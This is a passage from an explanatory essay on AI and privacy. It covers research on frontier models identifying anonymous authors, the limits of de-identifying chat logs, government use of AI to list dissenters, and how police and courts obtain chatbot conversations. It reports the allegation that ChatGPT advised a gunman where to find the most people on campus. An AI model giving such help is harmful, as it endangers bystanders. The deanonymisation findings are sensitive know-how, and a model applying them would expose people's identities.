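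In November 2026 a much larger study, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues), answered most of these objections. The researchers gave models one text at a time, with no web search and no list of possible authors. Their largest collection was 15,136 reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine learning conference. The conference never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and could check the models' answers.

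Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 49%, Gemini 4 Argon 38% and GPT-6.1 Sol 22%. The study also included texts that appeared online after Opus 5.5's release. From a single Reddit comment, Fable 5.2 named the right username 31% of the time, almost twice as often as Opus 5.5, which was released less than two months earlier. A Reddit username is a pseudonym, but it links the comment to everything else the user has posted under it.

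These averages combine people whom the model almost always recognises with people it almost never does.

| Whose text | Fable 5.2 named the author |
|---|---|
| Reddit users with more than 500 posts in that forum over the past year | 69% |
| Reddit users with no posts there over the past year | 2% |
| Fiction writers with over 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book review site | 100% |
| Fiction writers with no Goodreads profile | 4% |
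| ICML reviewers whose names the model rated as very familiar | 76% |
| ICML reviewers whose names it rated as unknown | 0% |

Piper's failures with her unpublished friends fit this pattern, as does the high score on the ICML reviews, since many reviewers are researchers with published papers. Someone who writes only to a chatbot and to family faces little risk from this method, unless the searcher has other samples of their writing.

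When a model identifies a writer, the effects of style and subject matter are hard to separate. For 34 recent research papers, Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to name two people working on the topic. It named an author for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked to name an author, it succeeded for 76%. Topic therefore explains much of the success, and the rest is not all due to style, because a full text also contains technical detail and citations. In a separate test, Opus 5.5's score on Reddit comments fell from 17% to 10% after another model rewrote them to disguise their style.

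Which clue gave a writer away matters if they write about a different subject and hope to remain unrecognised, but otherwise it may not. The best evidence that a model can recognise a writer on a new subject is still Piper's film review and novel, and Werdmüller's story is evidence against it.

A searcher can also use the model's confidence to judge which answers to trust. On the recent texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. That would give a journalist a useful lead, but roughly one in eight of those answers named the wrong person. Piper expects employers to be able to identify who wrote anonymous workplace reviews this way within a year or two. The study makes this plausible for people who write a lot in public, though short texts are harder. Fable 5.2 named the right author for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43%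 of those over 4,000.

### What deleting names from a log achieves

Deleting names removes the easiest way to identify most people, which is to look them up. The 3.4% in Wen and Li's search suggests that a stranger using web search would fail to identify most people from one redacted interview. But a chat log covering several months holds far more detail than an interview, and nobody has run the same search on complete chat histories.

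People remain exposed when their circumstances are unusual and documented elsewhere. Wen and Li ran a standard tool that masks names of people, places and organisations on 143 of their invented interviews, in each of which at least one model had already identified the person. Average accuracy across 12 model set-ups fell only from 75% to 62%, and at least one set-up still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. The tool changed 0.42% of the characters. It left ordinary phrases in place, such as descriptions of someone's role, their project and how long they had worked on it, and together these were enough to identify the person.

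More careful editing works better. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, started with 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that an agent had traced to a person or a small group. After standard name removal, three models still identified between 26 and 40 of them. After a language model also replaced identifying contextual details with vaguer ones, they identified between 0 and 7. The edited interviews kept about three quarters of the information that the paper's benchmark counted as useful for research. The attacking models were not the strongest now available, so the protection may not last.

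Rewriting prompts to remove identifying details and unusual style does not reliably hide people from a provider that already has their earlier chats. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, studied services that pass users' prompts to an AI provider without names or IP addresses. In two collections of real conversations, they treated the older ones as the provider's records of known users and tried to match the newer ones to them by similarity. In a small set of programmers' chats, they correctly linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of about 30 known users. In a larger set of general chats, where a typical conversation contained only 45 words from the user, they did so for up to about 10%. Rewriting the prompts made little difference.

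The threshold for these figures was loose enough that the system also wrongly linked 10% of the users who had no earlier chats. If the general set had as many of these new users as known ones, at least half of the system's links would be wrong. Pham and colleagues' result for general chats is therefore a reason not to rely on such a service for complete anonymity, but police could not treat a single match as proof.

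How well removing the name from a log protects the user depends on what the reader already knows. This is also a problem when a court orders a company to hand over de-identified logs. Samira has published nothing, so a stranger who read her four questions would probably conclude only that they came from a foreign worker in an unnamed city. But her employer knows which laboratory technicians have visas that expire in March, and if there is only one, the employer can identify her without a language model.

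## From individual profiles to lists of dissenters

Samira's employer starts with a handful of technicians and works out which of them asked about a visa. A government looking for its critics may instead start with millions of logs with names attached, and it has to work out which of those people are dissenters, meaning people whose views or associations it wants to suppress or punish.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might make it "frighteningly plausible" to produce a complete list of the people who disagree with a government on any number of issues, even if they have never shown it openly. He added that an AI that read billions of conversations could notice disloyal groups forming and help crush them while they were still small. An earlier survey of the harms of language models, cited in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance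 Assistant?* (2026), had already warned that these models could make it cheaper to classify political dissent automatically.

Amodei was describing a future system, more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and running as millions of copies. He thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably more, and he stressed that he was describing risks without claiming that they were likely. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, have accused Anthropic of stoking fear to influence regulation. That is a complaint about the company's motives, and the argument could be sound whatever they are. It needs five premises:

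- Records of what people think exist.
- AI can read all of them.
- AI can infer views that people have not stated.
- The authority can get hold of the records.
- The authority wants the list.

Records exist for people who use AI assistants, but someone who never uses one, or only asks it for recipes, leaves little to search. Amodei avoids this problem by assuming that the AI can read all the world's electronic communications, and perhaps spoken ones too. Chat logs alone could not produce a complete list of dissenters, but an incomplete list would still be a disaster for the people on it. The weaker claim, that a government could make a useful list, therefore matters just as much.

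### The labour of reading everything

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, shows how many people it used to take to watch a population. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the agency that kept its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informers for 1989, about one for every 85 of the country's 16 million inhabitants. Katja Hoyer points out that the Stasi at its peak had one officer for every 180 East Germans, while the Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, had about one for every 10,000 citizens.

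The Stasi had 2,192 officers in mail control in October 1989, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records, but they couldn't read everything. All letters passed through hidden checkpoints in the post offices, and officers opened only those that looked suspicious or had an address of interest. They usually had twelve hours to open, copy and reseal a letter before returning it to the post.

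According to an internal Stasi thesis, one reader in the 1970s checked about 800 letters a day, or one every 36 seconds over an eight-hour shift. The Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, doubts that anyone could have kept this up, given the variety of handwriting and the growing list of things to look for. Human capacity also limited telephone surveillance. By the late 1980s the Stasi could in theory have listened to 4,000 domestic calls at once, but it had far too few people to analyse them.

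The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that a similar shortage of staff has protected Americans. He says that the law already lets the US government obtain much of the data that people share with companies, but that the government has lacked the staff to use it. He estimates that an AI model could process one frame every ten seconds from each of the 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States for about $30 billion a year, and he expects the price to fall tenfold each year.

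Text is much cheaper to process than video. As an illustration, 10 million users might have 1,000 prompts each, with each prompt and its reply totalling 500 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). At Patel's price of 10 cents per million tokens, a model could read one user's log for 5 cents and all of them for $500,000. People reading 800 prompts a day, 250 days a year, would need a total of 50,000 working years. A better model might cost a hundred times as much, but many governments could afford $50 million.

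### The work that automation leaves

A secret police force also has to gather information and act on it. AI assistants do some of the gathering, because their users write down things that the Stasi would have needed an informer to overhear. But the records are patchy, and someone still has to question, arrest and guard the people on the list.

Amodei thinks this need for human helpers limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because people often refuse to carry out the most inhumane orders. Patel gives the example of East German border guards who refused to shoot at people escaping to the West in 1989. Both expect AI to remove this limit. Amodei also worries about democracies, because AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round the safeguards that normally stop the army and intelligence services from turning on citizens.

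Some punishments don't require physical force. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), imagines a tax authority with AI agents as its workforce. Its leaders could open investigations into large numbers of political enemies, and no clerk would leak the plan or refuse to take part. Even an agent with good values might not help, because it would see only the file in front of it and, unlike a human clerk who reads the news, might not know that its target was chosen for political reasons.

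The same could happen with work permits, benefits or travel bans. Mass detention is harder to automate because it takes guards and police officers, at least until machines can replace them. So AI greatly reduces the labour needed to compile a list of people and impose administrative penalties on them, but it helps much less with detaining them.

A provider could forbid such uses or train its models to refuse them. Patel expects this to delay governments only briefly, because by 2028 they could run a capable enough open model, which anyone can download.

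### How many people on the list would be dissenters

On current evidence, the weakest premise is that AI can infer views people have not stated, especially political ones. Also, if dissenters are a small minority, even a fairly accurate search will mostly flag people who are not dissenters.

Suppose a government searches the logs of 10 million users, of whom 100,000 (1%) are dissenters. The table compares two invented tests. The false-positive rate is the share of non-dissenters whom a test flags.

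| | Broad test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 45% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 0.1% |
| Dissenters flagged | 80,000 | 45,000 |
| Other people flagged | 1,980,000 | 9,900 |
| Total flagged | 2,060,000 | 54,900 |
| Precision | 3.9% | 82% |
| Dissenters missed | 20,000 | 55,000 |

The broad test is right about 80% of dissenters and 80% of the other 9.9 million people. The fifth of those 9.9 million that it wrongly flags outnumber the dissenters it finds by almost 25 to one. Even if it found every dissenter, its precision would rise only to 4.8%. The strict test has higher precision because it flags so few non-dissenters, though it misses more than half of the dissenters.

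If only one user in 1,000 were a dissenter, the strict test would flag 4,500 dissenters and 9,990 other users, and its precision would fall to 31%.

The best published results on political inference are closer to the broad test. Lee and colleagues' highest F1 score was 0.85, for Reddit users from two equally common parties. If the errors fell evenly on both parties, the method would wrongly flag about 15% of people outside the group it was looking for. If 1% of people were dissenters, only about 5% of those flagged would be dissenters, assuming dissent is as easy to recognise as an American's party affiliation.

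A government can improve a poor list by applying a second test to the people on it. If the second test had the same error rates as the broad test, it would cut the 2.06 million people flagged to 460,000, including 64,000 dissenters, and raise precision to 14%. This only works if the two tests' errors are unrelated, and a second reading of the same log would probably repeat the first one's error about Samira's question about the march. Phone records or an informer's report might clear her or add another reason to suspect her.

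The future AI that Amodei describes would presumably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o. But it still couldn't infer an opinion that has left no trace in anything it can read, so his word "complete" is hard to defend even if the technology develops as he assumes.

The government can also change what counts as dissent. A list of everyone who disagrees with it about anything would be useless, because it would include almost the whole population. If each person had an 80% chance of agreeing with the government on each of 20 unrelated issues, only about 1% would agree on all of them. Real opinions tend to be correlated, so the true share would be higher, but the government would still have to choose which disagreements to treat as dissent.

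A government might choose signs of disloyalty that are easy to find. According to DW, anything could arouse the Stasi's suspicion, including a joke about the head of state, non-conformist music or a letter with a Western stamp. If a government treats asking a chatbot certain questions as disloyal in itself, such as how to install a VPN (software that hides a user's internet traffic), it can use a keyword search to find the people who asked. It doesn't need to infer anything about them, because everyone it finds is disloyal by its own definition.

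### Why errors restrain a court more than a repressive state

How sure an authority needs to be before it punishes someone depends on how it weighs the two kinds of mistake. Let B be the harm it sees in letting a dissenter go and C the harm it sees in punishing the wrong person. If p is the probability that someone is a dissenter, punishing them makes sense to the authority when

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C).

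The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If C is ten times B, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. A court that followed this rule could not convict anyone merely for being on the strict test's list, because only 82% of the people on it are dissenters. (A court should not convict anyone for their opinions at all, but the same reasoning applies to a search for terrorists.) A secret police force that thinks missing one dissenter is 50 times worse than detaining one innocent person has a threshold of 1/51, or about 2%, so even the broad list is good enough.

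Courts also have procedures that reveal mistakes, such as letting the accused see the evidence, call witnesses and appeal. Secret police can operate without these procedures, and if their aim is to frighten people, punishing some at random may even help.

Errors do waste a repressive state's time. If an officer takes one working day to investigate each person and works 250 days a year, the strict list would occupy 220 officers for a year and the broad list 8,240, nearly four times as many as the Stasi had in mail control. The state therefore has a practical reason to want a more accurate list, but it can also save time by not investigating the people on it.

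### Xinjiang's policing platform

China's government has detained people from lists of this kind. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examined the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. The organisation obtained the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform and had a security company reverse-engineer the app.

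The platform collects data about everyone in the region, including their movements, phones and electricity use, and links it to their identity card numbers. It alerts officials to what the authorities call "micro-clues", such as using someone else's phone or using more electricity than normal. The app also flags 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many VPNs, as well as habits like avoiding the front door. It prompts officers to investigate people whose relatives have foreign links. The government justifies the system as a defence against terrorism, but Human Rights Watch found that many, if not most, of the behaviours had no clear connection to terrorism.

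The system uses such clues to generate lists of people for officials to consider detaining. Official documents instruct them that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken", which suggests a threshold much closer to 2% than to 91%.

People on these lists have been interrogated without a lawyer, and some have been tortured. The authorities keep others under house arrest, or bar them from public places or from leaving their home area. Officials don't have to tell people what data they collect or what it is for, so someone listed by mistake may not know what to correct. It is also hard to prove that you don't hold an opinion, because the police would expect a real dissenter to deny it too.

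Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the authorities held up to a million people in political education camps. The researchers had no password and never connected to the platform's servers, so they could establish what officials were looking for, but not how many detentions the platform led to or how many of its flags were wrong even by the government's own standards.

Surveillance in Xinjiang also still relied on human labour, despite automation. Officials went from house to house asking whether families owned exercise equipment or how they kept in touch with relatives abroad. The app assigned the officials tasks and scored their performance, so it monitored them as well as the residents.

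The case is a limited guide to what a government could do with chat logs. The version of the app that the researchers examined dates from 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and its clues are mostly actions, such as refuelling a car or leaving town, rather than opinions inferred from what people wrote. The campaign also targeted ethnic groups that the state could already identify from its own records, whereas dissenters are scattered through the population. A chat log might even provide an innocent explanation for some of the clues, since someone whose electricity use has gone up may have asked an assistant which heater to buy. However, a police force with a low threshold has little reason to look for such explanations.

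### Registers that governments turned against the people in them

The AI Amodei describes would get its records by hacking into computer systems. Governments have often had an easier way, because they already held the records, or controlled the office that did, and could put them to a new use. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) lists ten cases in which population data contributed to serious human rights abuses, or in which officials tried to expand such data when abuse was highly likely.

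The Netherlands had completed a comprehensive population register before Germany invaded in 1940. In 1938 the country's chief statistician, H. W. Methorst, had praised its benefits for local administration and social research. By early 1941 his successor as head of the registration office, J. L. Lentz, had adapted the register to create special registers of Jews and Gypsies. These registers, together with identity cards, helped the occupiers find people and deport them to the death camps.

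About 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France. The three countries differed in many other ways, so these figures don't show how much of the difference was due to the register. A comparison within the Netherlands is better evidence. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many refugees had avoided registration. People who had already fled once may also have been quicker to go into hiding.

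The Dutch population register was a much better tool for finding Jews than a chat log would be. It recorded the religion and current address of nearly everyone, whereas a chat log covers only people who use the service, most of whom never mention their religion. A chat log would be better for finding critics of the government, because a population register doesn't record political opinions. With either kind of record, the purpose for which someone collects the data gives no protection once another authority controls it.

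In the United States, the country's own government, rather than an invader, used census data to help remove and intern Japanese Americans. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau issued the first of several special reports on people of Japanese ancestry, based on the 1940 census. It then provided the military with population counts for small areas and maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. It also sent a senior expert, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with the removal and internment.

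When Seltzer and Anderson wrote their article, they knew of no definitive evidence that the Census Bureau had handed over names. They later found that it did so in 1943 for people in the Washington area. But the army could use the bureau's maps without names, because they showed which streets to go to. A provider that refuses to release individual logs could do similar damage by sharing the number of prompts about a protest from each neighbourhood. These counts would be less useful for targeting dissenters, who rarely live as close together as many Japanese Americans did. The Census Bureau was also part of the government, while private companies hold most chat logs and can challenge a demand in court.

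In the 1930s the Belgian colonial administration used Rwanda's register to sort people into Hutu and Tutsi, which until then had been fairly loose categories. The register was still in use in 1994, and the organisers of the genocide used it to plan the killings. A model's guess about someone's politics could become an official fact in much the same way if police copied it into a database without recording how uncertain it was. Unlike the Rwandan lists, a chat profile has no official standing to begin with.

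These cases also bear on whether an authority would want a list. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI can extend the reach of authoritarian practices and lower their cost, though it does not create them, and that such practices also occur outside authoritarian states. In the twentieth-century cases that Seltzer and Anderson studied, career opportunism and professional zeal seemed to motivate the people who helped more than ideology, patriotism or fear did. Lentz, Dedrick and J. C. Capt, the director of the US Census Bureau, were all well regarded in their fields.

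Seltzer and Anderson selected their ten cases for the harm involved, so the cases can't show how often governments misuse such data. Most censuses have probably never led to anything similar. Seltzer and Anderson think confidentiality laws generally work in normal times, but in crises governments have changed or ignored these laws. Congress set aside the confidentiality of the US census in both world wars. In the second, Capt offered to help the military check confidential information about individual Japanese Americans before the bill to lift confidentiality had reached Congress.

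## How police and courts obtain conversations

An official who wants to read a conversation log usually has to get it from the company that holds it or from the user's own devices. The company may volunteer the log, or a court may order the company to give it to the police or to the other side in a lawsuit. The features that make a chatbot useful, such as memory and logging, also make its records easier to search and disclose (Christakis, 2026, *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*). The law treats those records as ordinary business records, even when they contain something that would be confidential if the user had told it to a doctor.

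### When the provider calls the police

OpenAI's automated systems scan ChatGPT conversations for signs of serious violence and send worrying cases to human reviewers. The reviewers decide whether the user broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police.

US law lets a provider disclose a conversation without a warrant or other approval from a judge if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's policy on government requests uses the same standard (OpenAI, 2026). Disclosure is voluntary, so each company sets its own threshold. Christakis notes that the rule was written for email and messaging, and that the public knows almost nothing about the companies' criteria, how many users they refer to police or how often they are wrong.

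US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material. OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Reporting users in large numbers is therefore already routine for one category of content, and a government that made companies report another category would be extending an existing system.

Most public criticism so far has been that AI companies report too little to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI's system flagged the account of a young woman in British Columbia. The law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, which is critical of the company, reports that about a dozen employees reviewed her activity and that some wanted to contact the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". On 10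 February 2026 she killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and that the province's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient".

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will refer them, and under the new rules it would have reported this account. She also disclosed that the killer had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the killer's name.

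The Florida State University case is partly about ChatGPT's answers. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), the state's attorney general alleges that ChatGPT advised the gunman on when and where on campus he would encounter the most people. The Florida and Canadian shootings have fuelled a debate about how far companies should monitor and flag conversations (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

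OpenAI reports some users to law enforcement. In August 2026, a Florida man was arrested after the company told the FBI that he had described a plan to murder his ex-girlfriend (OECD, *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida*, 2026).

Alerting police to conversations also carries risks. A 37-year-old man in Strasbourg asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an agent of the CIA, Mossad or the French intelligence service. The FBI alerted the French authorities, and an elite police unit arrested him on 3 April 2026. Particle.news' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg* reports that officers found no weapon and that prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems. OpenAI has warned that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turn up unannounced.

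Lowering the threshold makes such mistakes more common, and they are hard to avoid because so few users are planning an attack. Suppose a service has 800 million users, 100 of whom are planning one. If reviewers find all 100 and wrongly refer only one in a million of the others, the police receive about 900 names, about 800 of which belong to people who were planning nothing. Some of those 800 will have written angrily about a politician.

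### A warrant for a known user

When police already have a suspect, they can demand that person's records. In the United States, the main law governing these demands is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that the legal process the Act requires ranges from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the data. A subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval, can be enough for a name and other basic account details. Police generally need a warrant to obtain the contents of communications, and a judge may issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

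Congress passed the act long before chatbots existed, so it isn't obvious that a person typing to a machine is communicating with anyone, or that a prompt counts as the "contents" of a communication. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn writes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication for over 20 years, although only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries and text entered in web forms as contents. A prompt is the same kind of thing, and the system's reply also conveys the substance of the exchange.

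Federal investigators seem to agree. They cited the act when they applied for a warrant to OpenAI in 2025, though Pfefferkorn cautions that an agent may have copied the wording from an older application. The FBI also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's assistant. That warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown. OpenAI's policy is to disclose content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy is vaguer, referring to "a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

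A warrant requirement protects Samira from an official who is merely curious about her, but not from one who can link her to a suspected crime. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant for the ChatGPT records of Kim, a defendant in a securities-fraud case.

Deleting chats may not keep them from the police. American agencies can have a provider preserve an account's data for 90 days while they apply for a warrant, and anything the user deletes during that time stays available to them. They can also search a phone without going through the provider. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which a vandalism suspect gave police his passcode and they found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

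### How often governments ask

Transparency reports give the number of government requests but not what the agencies were investigating. The table combines OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025, OpenAI's latest figures, and Anthropic's reports for both halves of 2025.

| Company and period | Account details | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
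| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose about elevenfold in 18 months, from 71 to 794. That is still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and far smaller than a search for dissenters across a population would be. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content in response to 62 of the 75 requests for it. These disclosures covered 84 accounts, so most must have concerned a single account. OpenAI was stricter with emergency requests, providing data for only one of ten.

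The figures don't include cases that OpenAI refers to the police, and they don't separate demands for a named user from searches for an unknown one. Companies report secret national-security orders only in wide ranges and after a delay. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for 2024, so it may have received none.

### Searching for whoever typed a prompt

In a reverse search, police start with a place, a query or a prompt and look for the users who match it. The first known federal example involving a chatbot became public in October 2025. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations had been chatting with the unidentified administrator of several child-abuse sites on the dark web. The administrator mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his exchanges with it, which were unrelated to the crimes. In one, he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star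 Trek*.

Investigators obtained a warrant that described the user by this prompt, its approximate date of 18 April 2025, and ChatGPT's replies. The warrant required OpenAI to provide his name, login details, IP addresses and session histories for that month. According to Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, it also covered payment data and details of his other conversations, and OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet. The government has since arrested a suspect.

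Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited. Agents had good evidence that a particular person had committed a crime, and lengthy replies to an odd question were very unlikely to appear in anyone else's account. She contrasts it with a warrant for everyone who searched for an address where a fire broke out. That warrant might identify the arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

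Police could use the same method to find out who typed a political prompt. If someone breaks windows during Saturday's march, they might seek the accounts of everyone who asked ChatGPT about the march's route. They would be investigating a real crime, and could argue that the person responsible had probably looked up the route. They would also get a list of people interested in the march, including Samira, whatever her reason for asking. Like a keyword search for questions about VPNs, this search would not require police to guess anyone's beliefs.

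The Sherlock Holmes warrant remains the best-documented example, so a political version is still a prediction. OpenAI might not comply with one, because its policy requires government requests to "unambiguously identify" the accounts they concern, and a demand for everyone who asked about a march would not do that. But Pfefferkorn points out that if the company can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably find many. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) similarly accepts that the child-abuse request was appropriate but warns that others could misuse the technique without safeguards.

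Reverse searches of location data spread quickly once Google began to comply with them. Google received its first such warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. At one point they made up over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. In July 2025 Google moved the data from its servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer these demands.

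### The third-party doctrine and *Chatrie*

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, determines whether the US Constitution limits reverse prompt searches. The police normally need a warrant for a search, but obtaining information does not always count as a search. Under the third-party doctrine, people often lose constitutional protection for records they hand to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979, reasoning that the customers had shared the information voluntarily and had taken the risk that the company would pass it on.

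In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to apply the doctrine to a week of records showing which mobile-phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. It reasoned mainly that the records revealed far more than a list of phone numbers did, and that customers had not really chosen to share them because nobody could take part in modern life without a phone. The Court called its decision narrow, which left the status of other digital records unclear.

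In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended that reasoning to a reverse search. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had obtained a warrant for Google's location records of every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied data on 19 users without their names. Officers chose nine to examine further, then had Google name three, including Okello Chatrie.

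The Court held that the police carried out a search when they acquired his location data, even though the data covered only two hours and came from a company. The government argued that Google's location service was optional. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that almost everything on a smartphone is optional in that sense, and that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

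The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid and whether one warrant can cover many people whom nobody suspects individually. Two justices would have ruled the later steps unlawful, because the officers chose whom to examine more closely without returning to a judge. They noted that the police first wanted fuller data on all 19 people and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about such warrants. In 2024 one ruled that they are "general warrants", which allow the open-ended searches that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent.

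### Whether *Chatrie* covers prompts

The decision concerns location, and no justice mentioned chatbots. The argument for extending it to prompts relies on Kagan's description of location history as a personal journal, comparable to the emails, documents and photographs that people regard as their own even when a company stores them. A chat log is more like a journal than a list of map coordinates is. Suarez and Mieczkowski also cite *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court ruling that the government needs a warrant to read emails held by a provider. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but not with the majority's reasoning, would ask instead whether the data is the user's property. He gave weight to Chatrie's ability to edit, export and delete his location history, and chatbot users have at least some of the same control over their chats.

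On the other side, users type every prompt themselves and intend the company's system to process it, whereas phones record location in the background. An AI company is also the recipient of the messages, as the bank was in the 1976 case, while an email provider mostly carries them to somebody else. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, wrote that search histories still fall "squarely within the third-party doctrine", although he feared that the majority's reasoning would eventually protect them too. Fallon, a lawyer writing about *Chatrie*, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court had recently found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches. Colorado's highest court decided the opposite in 2023, under its state constitution. It also held that warrants for search histories need especially close scrutiny, because searching is a form of free expression.

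The argument for protecting prompts seems stronger. Kagan's list included documents and calendar entries, which users also send to companies deliberately, so doing that is probably not enough to lose protection. But she mentioned those records as a comparison and did not rule on them. Before the decision, Pfefferkorn predicted that lower courts would find ways to read it narrowly, as many did with *Carpenter*.

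A ruling that police need a warrant would not settle what a reverse prompt warrant may cover. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) raises the same question about search terms, and notes that nobody yet knows whether police can draft a valid warrant even for location data.

The remedy for an illegal search is also weak. Courts can exclude the evidence, but they usually admit it if officers relied on a warrant in good faith, so Chatrie will probably gain nothing from his victory. Someone on a list of people who asked about a march may never be charged, in which case there would be no trial from which to exclude the list. A warrant requirement also does not clearly apply to personal data that an agency buys from a broker.

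### Canada's different starting point

Canadian courts have not adopted the American third-party doctrine. In *R v Spencer* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada held that police had carried out a search when an internet company identified the customer behind an IP address for them without court authorisation. Ten years later, in *R v Bykovets*, it held by five to four that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the IP address itself. American police can often get both pieces of information with a subpoena. An investigator in Canada trying to identify who wrote an anonymous prompt would therefore normally have to persuade a judge earlier than an American one would.

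This does not always help the person identified, and in *Spencer* the court admitted the evidence anyway. It also does little to stop a company from voluntarily giving police a conversation in an emergency. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers pressed OpenAI to do more, and O'Leary agreed to their request for a direct point of contact with the country's police. Canada is stricter than the United States about what police may demand, but its government wants companies to report more on their own initiative.

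### Conversations as evidence in lawsuits

Parties to civil lawsuits can also obtain conversations through a court. In 2025, a federal court hearing a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those that users had deleted or marked as temporary. EFF, an American digital-rights group, objected that the court had relied on an unsupported claim that people who delete their chats are probably hiding copyright infringement. The court later scaled the order back, but data that OpenAI had already preserved remained available to the litigants.

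In December 2025, according to Christakis, the court ordered OpenAI to give opposing lawyers 20 million conversations. Within three months the demand had grown by a further 108 million. The conversations were de-identified, and the lawyers were looking for copied articles rather than users' political views. But de-identification only partly protects users, and almost all of these users had nothing to do with the dispute. The copyright case thus exposed far more conversations than all the government requests in OpenAI's transparency reports.

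Christakis notes that litigants can also seek one person's chats in an ordinary divorce, employment or business dispute, and that European procedure allows this too. If Samira sued her employer for unfair dismissal, its lawyers could ask for her question about sick leave. They might ask her for it directly, without involving the provider. If a civil request goes to OpenAI, the company promises to notify the user before disclosing anything, where that is legally possible and appropriate (OpenAI, 2026).

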